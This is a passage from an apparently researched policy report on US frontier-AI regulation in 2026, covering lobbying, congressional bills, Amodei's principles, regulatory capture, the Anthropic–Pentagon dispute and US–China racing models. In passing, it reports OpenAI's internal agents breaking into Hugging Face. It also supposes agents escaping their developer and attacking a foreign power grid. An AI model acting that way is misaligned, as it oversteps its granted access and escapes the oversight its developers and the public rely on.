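Companies also try to influence lawmakers. Meta reported spending about $26m on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3m. Meta's figure covers everything it lobbies on, including taxes and children's use of social media, so it is a poor measure of its lobbying on frontier AI.

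Campaign spending is easier to connect to the dispute over AI laws. Much of it goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Source of money | Amount | Recipient and aim |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | $25m in 2025 | Leading the Future, which wants one national standard and opposes strict state laws |
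| Anthropic | $20m, announced in February 2026 | Public First Action, which supports candidates in favour of AI safeguards |
| Meta | $65m, reported in February 2026 | Its own groups, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A month after the group announced its campaign against him, OpenAI welcomed the amended act. The money for the campaign came from OpenAI's president personally, not from the company, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But a legislator considering a stricter bill will notice both the campaign and the company's statement.

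Anthropic's donation supports its claim that it wants regulation, though a company can also use friendly candidates to obtain the particular law it prefers.

### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the terms reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500m in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI would get $300m over three years, about ten times its present budget. In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it.

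The draft's maximum penalty was $1m per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost a company about $30m, compared with at most $1m under California's SB 53. But a national law that starts out stricter can still prevent California from responding to a new danger. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

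Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as co-author. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

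In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

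In October Politico obtained another draft, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under this bill, the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1bn in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of SB 53 and the laws modelled on it.

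Anthropic said that the draft followed its June framework. But in June Amodei had wanted the government to block models that tests showed to pose an unacceptable risk, a standard that doesn't require the danger to be imminent. A flaw that would let terrorists design a weapon two years from now might be an unacceptable risk today without being an imminent one. The draft also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's condition that only a law as strong as its framework should replace state laws.

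Involving a judge is reasonable because it would protect all developers from officials with a grudge. Amodei had also asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic had some experience of hostile officials. After its dispute with the Defense Department, it had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June on the government's orders. But if only a court could stop a model, a truly dangerous one could stay in use until the court ruled.

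Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's leaked AI bill "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that others were more critical and that the reaction put Anthropic on the defensive.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his own outline of a federal law in the essay that announced Anthropic's delay. It has five principles:

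- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the dangers each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. Laws on commercial releases alone miss the period when a model works inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
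- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require them at every frontier developer.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a new frontier model to help build a better one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.
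- **Pacing.** The government could stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had passed a set threshold if its safeguards hadn't kept up.

Anthropic has already adopted weaker forms of some of these, such as its 14-day wait. InfoCom reports that Amodei argues voluntary steps aren't enough because a single company that abandons its promises can endanger the public. He wants the federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law.

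The essay would give the government much more power to stop a model than Anthropic's October draft.

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as described in November | Imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three causes | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
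| Amodei's November essay | A failed test, or abilities above a threshold without matching safeguards | The government, in a way Congress would settle |

Bullock praised the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he says the company has backed only one federal bill on frontier AI safety, and that the bill contained none of the essay's sensible ideas. He doesn't believe Anthropic wrote such a weak bill by mistake. He predicts that the company will keep fighting strong laws, and suggests testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support it publicly.

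Bullock's "none" is too harsh, because the October draft included mandatory tests and outside evaluators. But he is right that a bill is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is. Even a weak law that a company lobbied for changes what the company must do, while an essay commits Anthropic to very little.

Other critics think even the full five principles are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, says nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it.

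### Where the proposals stood in December

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals. Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to improve AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version is close to several of Amodei's principles, so Anthropic's response to it would approximate Bullock's test well.

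The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when all unfinished bills lapse. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump opposes a slowdown, and if he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quotes Cruz as hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk, so some Republican votes are plausible. But Republicans have mostly wanted to override state laws, and many Democrats want to protect them.

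### Stigler and regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of why companies seek regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation rather than having it forced on them, because the state can give them things the market can't, such as subsidies, fixed prices, and barriers against new competitors. A rule that raises prices slightly may cost each customer a few dollars a year, which is barely noticeable and too little to organise a protest over, while each company gains millions. So companies offer politicians money and votes in return for such rules.

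One of Stigler's examples is a limit on the weight of trucks. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more. A load does the same damage to a road however many stations the truck serves. But only trucks that ran between stations competed with the railway, so a law that appeared to protect roads also protected railways.

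Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, and others claim that safety rules protect the leading companies in a similar way. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that RAISE would "crown the existing tech giants" while smaller developers struggled with red tape, Transformer reported. Fixed compliance costs make this a reasonable worry. If a law required every developer to hire a $20m audit team, most start-ups would have to give up or sell themselves to a larger company.

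But most of these laws exempt start-ups. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, so the $20m would be at most 4 per cent of a covered developer's revenue. Cohere's revenue was about half the $500m threshold at the end of 2025. Anthropic's framework covers developers of very large models if they earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending threshold matters because a well-funded company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

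Rules that apply only above a threshold give a company just below it a reason to stay there. They also let a small developer sell a cheap model without doing the safety work its larger rivals must do. The larger companies can then fairly complain that the rules are unequal, because such rules put the leaders at a disadvantage instead of protecting them.

The companies' conduct also doesn't fit the simple version of Gomez's claim well. If strict rules protected the leaders, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it. Even Chamber of Progress, which warned that RAISE would help the biggest companies, has Google among its backers. Transformer concluded from the 2025 submissions that companies hadn't invented the dangers of AI to get regulation.

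Anthropic is the harder case because it has asked for rules that match its own practices. Amodei's proposed speed limit seems a poor way to protect Anthropic, since a company that leads in using AI to build AI would lose a good deal by waiting up to 90 days between steps, which would make its lead harder to extend. But Anthropic would gain from mandatory embedded evaluators, since it already has them and most rivals would have to catch up.

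Stigler's theory fits the campaign for preemption better than it fits the safety laws. Companies that can't prevent regulation may try to replace several strict laws with one mild one, and an official safety certificate would then be worth more to them than it should be. In Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticize Amodei's principles on similar grounds. They argue that nobody knows how to test reliably for a model's future dangers, so companies could carry on as before with the government's "stamp of approval".

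The politics of AI are also less favourable to industry than Stigler's theory suggests. The theory works best when customers don't care enough to organise, but in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A legislator who gives the industry what it wants may now lose more votes than they gain from the industry's money.

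### A minimum for the law and another standard in practice

A safety law sets a minimum that companies can choose to exceed, even if preemption limits what states can demand. But a law may weaken voluntary effort if companies treat the minimum as enough. Protection from lawsuits would make this more likely, since a developer that had met the legal standard would save no money by preventing further harm to outsiders. OpenAI asked for such protection in 2025, while Amodei now opposes it.

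Anthropic has written two safety frameworks: the Frontier Compliance Framework, which meets the requirements of SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one document and keep a different one "for real". He expects them to do the same with the risk assessments Amodei wants, and thinks Meta or xAI could easily write reports that satisfy a law without revealing much.

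SB 53 encourages companies to keep their stricter commitments out of the framework they write for the state, because they can be fined for breaking it. Suppose a company plans to test each model for 90 days but might sometimes need to stop after 60. If it commits to 90 days in the framework, it risks a fine of up to $1m each time it stops early. Its lawyers will tell it to commit to 60 days there and put the 90 days in a separate policy. A stricter penalty would make the lawyers more cautious about what the company includes in the framework.

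A company can have two documents without deceiving anyone. The state gets a promise it can enforce, and the company can set itself a higher goal without breaking the law whenever it falls short. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Alder couldn't claim to test for 90 days while secretly testing for 60. But California couldn't stop it from announcing next year that it had cut its own policy from 90 days to 70.

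## When the government has reasons of its own to race

In the example of Alder and Birch, the regulator only wants to punish a company that goes fast. But the US government also buys AI models, uses them in war, promotes the companies that make them and competes with other states, above all China. Each of these roles can give officials a reason to want models sooner or with fewer limits. People often argue for cooperation as if real governments were neutral and cared only about safety.

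### Four roles besides guardian

| Role | What officials want | Pressure on a company's safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Useful models on the government's own terms | To drop limits on use or lose the contract |
| Military user | Models that do what a commander asks, at once | To train models that refuse less |
| Promoter of national industry | Investment, exports and jobs | To put growth first, since officials avoid strict rules |
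| Rival of other states | A lead over other countries | To build and release better models quickly |

These interests sometimes conflict. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington has licensed some sales of advanced chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. A government that cared only about its lead over China would not license any.

Being a customer can also make officials more careful, because a government that repairs its own systems with a cybersecurity model has a reason to keep that model away from hackers. By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had opened one such model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted teams in American public bodies, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic hasn't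 said how many were serious.

The president directs both the Commerce Department, which tests models, and the Defense Department, which uses them. If the departments want different things from a developer, he decides which interest comes first, unless Congress or a court stops him.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to fire weapons without a person, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The department feared that a model that refused to cooperate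 during an operation could get people killed. It could also argue that elected officials, not a supplier, answer to voters for what the military does.

After the talks collapsed, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to bar Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain on 3 March. Officials normally reserve such bans for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The government can also forbid its contractors and subcontractors to use the products. Anthropic challenged the two decisions separately, and the courts disagreed with each other.

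| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did the department punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The court blocked the label permanently | The court upheld the label by two votes to one |

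The California judge, Rita Lin, called the label "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) considers that distinction central to the ruling. The appeals court held that the second law is broader and doesn't require bad intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It didn't contradict Lin's reading of the first law.

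The evidence that persuaded the appeals court matters for every developer. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

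Developers train models to refuse some requests as a safety measure. Under this ruling, such a refusal can help show that the developer is a national security risk, even if the developer intends no harm. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose limits on use conflict with its needs.

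On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

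Meanwhile, the department planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said the department didn't use Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Anthropic defended in public, so either its terms went further than the public argument suggested or Michael overstated them.

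### Refusing when a rival will accept

Critics cited by Axios said the deal OpenAI announced within hours of Anthropic's refusal left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. In July OpenAI published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" from its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

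As written, OpenAI's limits cover both of Anthropic's. The department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to interpret them. This would fit OpenAI's statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". But OpenAI may also have accepted looser definitions. For example, someone has to decide whether software that ranks targets for an officer "directs" a weapon.

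A government that punishes refusal has the opposite effect to the regulator in the example. Suppose being careful means refusing dangerous military terms, and the government imposes a penalty of 2 for refusing. Against a careful rival, Alder now gets 1 for being careful and 4 for going fast. Against a fast rival, it gets −2 for being careful and 1 for going fast. In both cases, being careful leaves Alder 3 worse off than going fast, compared with 1 before the penalty, so any fine meant to make care worthwhile has to be three times as large as before.

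Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of war. CNBC reported that the US military used even Anthropic's own models in its operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed. The punishment didn't ruin the company, which went public in November valued at almost $2 trillion. The refusal did make both limits a public issue, and OpenAI later published similar ones, though nobody knows whether OpenAI would have done so anyway.

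If OpenAI, Google and xAI had refused as well, the department would have had to accept the limits or use weaker models. But an agreement among rivals to refuse a customer could count as an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had agreed to stop representing poor defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would avoid this problem, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

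### The administration's case against slowing down

The day after Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump rejected the idea. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI wins". His argument runs:

1. The United States is ahead of China in AI.
2. The country that wins the race gains an enormous advantage.
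3. Slowing down could cost the United States its lead.
4. It should therefore keep going, and winning will itself help with the risks.

Trump also said that the people raising alarms were talking about "things that won't happen". The next day he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to an opinion piece by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express.

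Developers make a similar argument about authoritarian rivals. The second premise again assumes that the race has a finish line. The third depends on how much the United States slows down, because it could use part of its lead to work on safety and still be ahead.

The argument also isn't a reason to oppose safety measures that take little time or protect the lead. Better security for model weights, for instance, makes it harder for China to steal an American model. The administration's steps are mostly of this kind, since neither the June order on early access nor the Accord limits how fast companies develop more capable models. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and added that "we have to be careful".

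### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. On 25 September, after their meeting in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The main difference is that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

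An incident channel could prevent a disaster without requiring either country to slow down or reveal how its models work. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, which could use the channel to explain the accident quickly. But it would have to admit a failure to a rival, and perhaps reveal a weakness. The two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

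Bessent also said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, a requirement that resembles Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons. VOA points out that neither government put the agreement in a written statement, so it is even less binding than the companies' promises in the Accord.

### China's stated position

In May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asked in September about calls to slow down, he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and he called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process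 of global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down.

Chinese officials object most to the parts of Amodei's plan that would hold China back. Global Times, a state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). This response is predictable, since the plan asks China to cooperate on a slowdown while denying it chips. China is also looking for other partners, and in July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

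The Chinese government does see dangers in AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure. This is mainly a fear of what enemies might do with AI, which can be a reason to race as well as to cooperate. A shared fear of losing control of AI would give both governments a clearer interest in restraint.

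### A model of two racing states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two states would each pause developing superintelligence out of self-interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

In the model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states equally. If a pausing state wins, there is none. The choice depends on four parameters:

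- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win. At C = 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

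A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. If both states make the same choice, the leading one wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Suppose the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent but it accepts the 15 per cent risk, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6, so above that level a state that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only when C exceeds about 8.9, because pausing leaves it with a much smaller chance of winning.

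Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the trailing one races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table applies their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leading state's chance of winning if both choose the same | Preemption | In between | Safe Harmony |
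|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | Trust | C above 8.9 |
| 75% | C below 2.9 | Trust | C above 3.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Subversion | C above 3.7 |

States move towards a pause when they come to see a catastrophe as worse, or when the winner's advantage shrinks. When the states are level, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two limits in the top row from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty also helps, because racing then gives a smaller head start. In Trust, diplomacy can be enough if each state can check on the other. Checking is difficult because, as Sinha notes, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

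Sinha points out that "whoever wins AI wins" amounts to setting W at its maximum. Trump's other claim, that the dangers won't happen, may matter more. If a leader thinks racing carries a 1 per cent risk and expects the same head start as before, the limits in the top row rise to about 38 and 171. Two governments could then agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but race anyway because they think it very unlikely.

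Sinha also reads Amodei's plan as a case of Subversion, in which the United States slows down and uses export controls to stop China from catching up. He argues that cutting the trailing state's chip supply wouldn't make it stop, and that only a greater fear of catastrophe would. The formulas support this, but export controls could still reduce the danger. When the leading state starts with a 90 per cent chance of winning and pauses, the trailing state keeps racing and wins 33 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent. If controls raised the leading state's starting chance to 99 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 0.7 per cent.

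The model makes a pause look better than it would be in practice. Its equations always produce a winner, so even if both states pause, one of them safely gets superintelligence. Under a real ban, neither state would have superintelligence while the ban lasted.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are starting to see the danger as greater. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, statements by experts, Biden's 2023 executive order and the new safety institutes. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and none of this evidence shows what China's leaders believe. The model also treats each state as a single player, though they acknowledge that a president facing an election may choose differently from a state that plans for decades.

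### Britain and the European Union

Constantin (2026) says in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute couldn't have taken this shape in Europe. One likely reason is that the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, while national governments run the armed forces and buy their equipment. A developer that refused a defence ministry's terms wouldn't have that ministry's political superior as its safety regulator. But the Act exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so it wouldn't protect limits like Anthropic's either.

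European governments also have companies to promote. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to compete with American companies. The European Union adopted binding rules anyway. Cooperation is firmer there because a developer that wants to sell its models in Europe can't end its duties by withdrawing a promise.

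Britain has no comparable law. In 2025 its government signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI that included work on safety. It also hoped to use their models in public services and, in OpenAI's case, to attract investment. AISI can test a model only if the developer consents, and the White House can discourage developers from consenting, as it did in September 2026. The British government has less reason than the American government to hurry these companies, but it also has less power over them.
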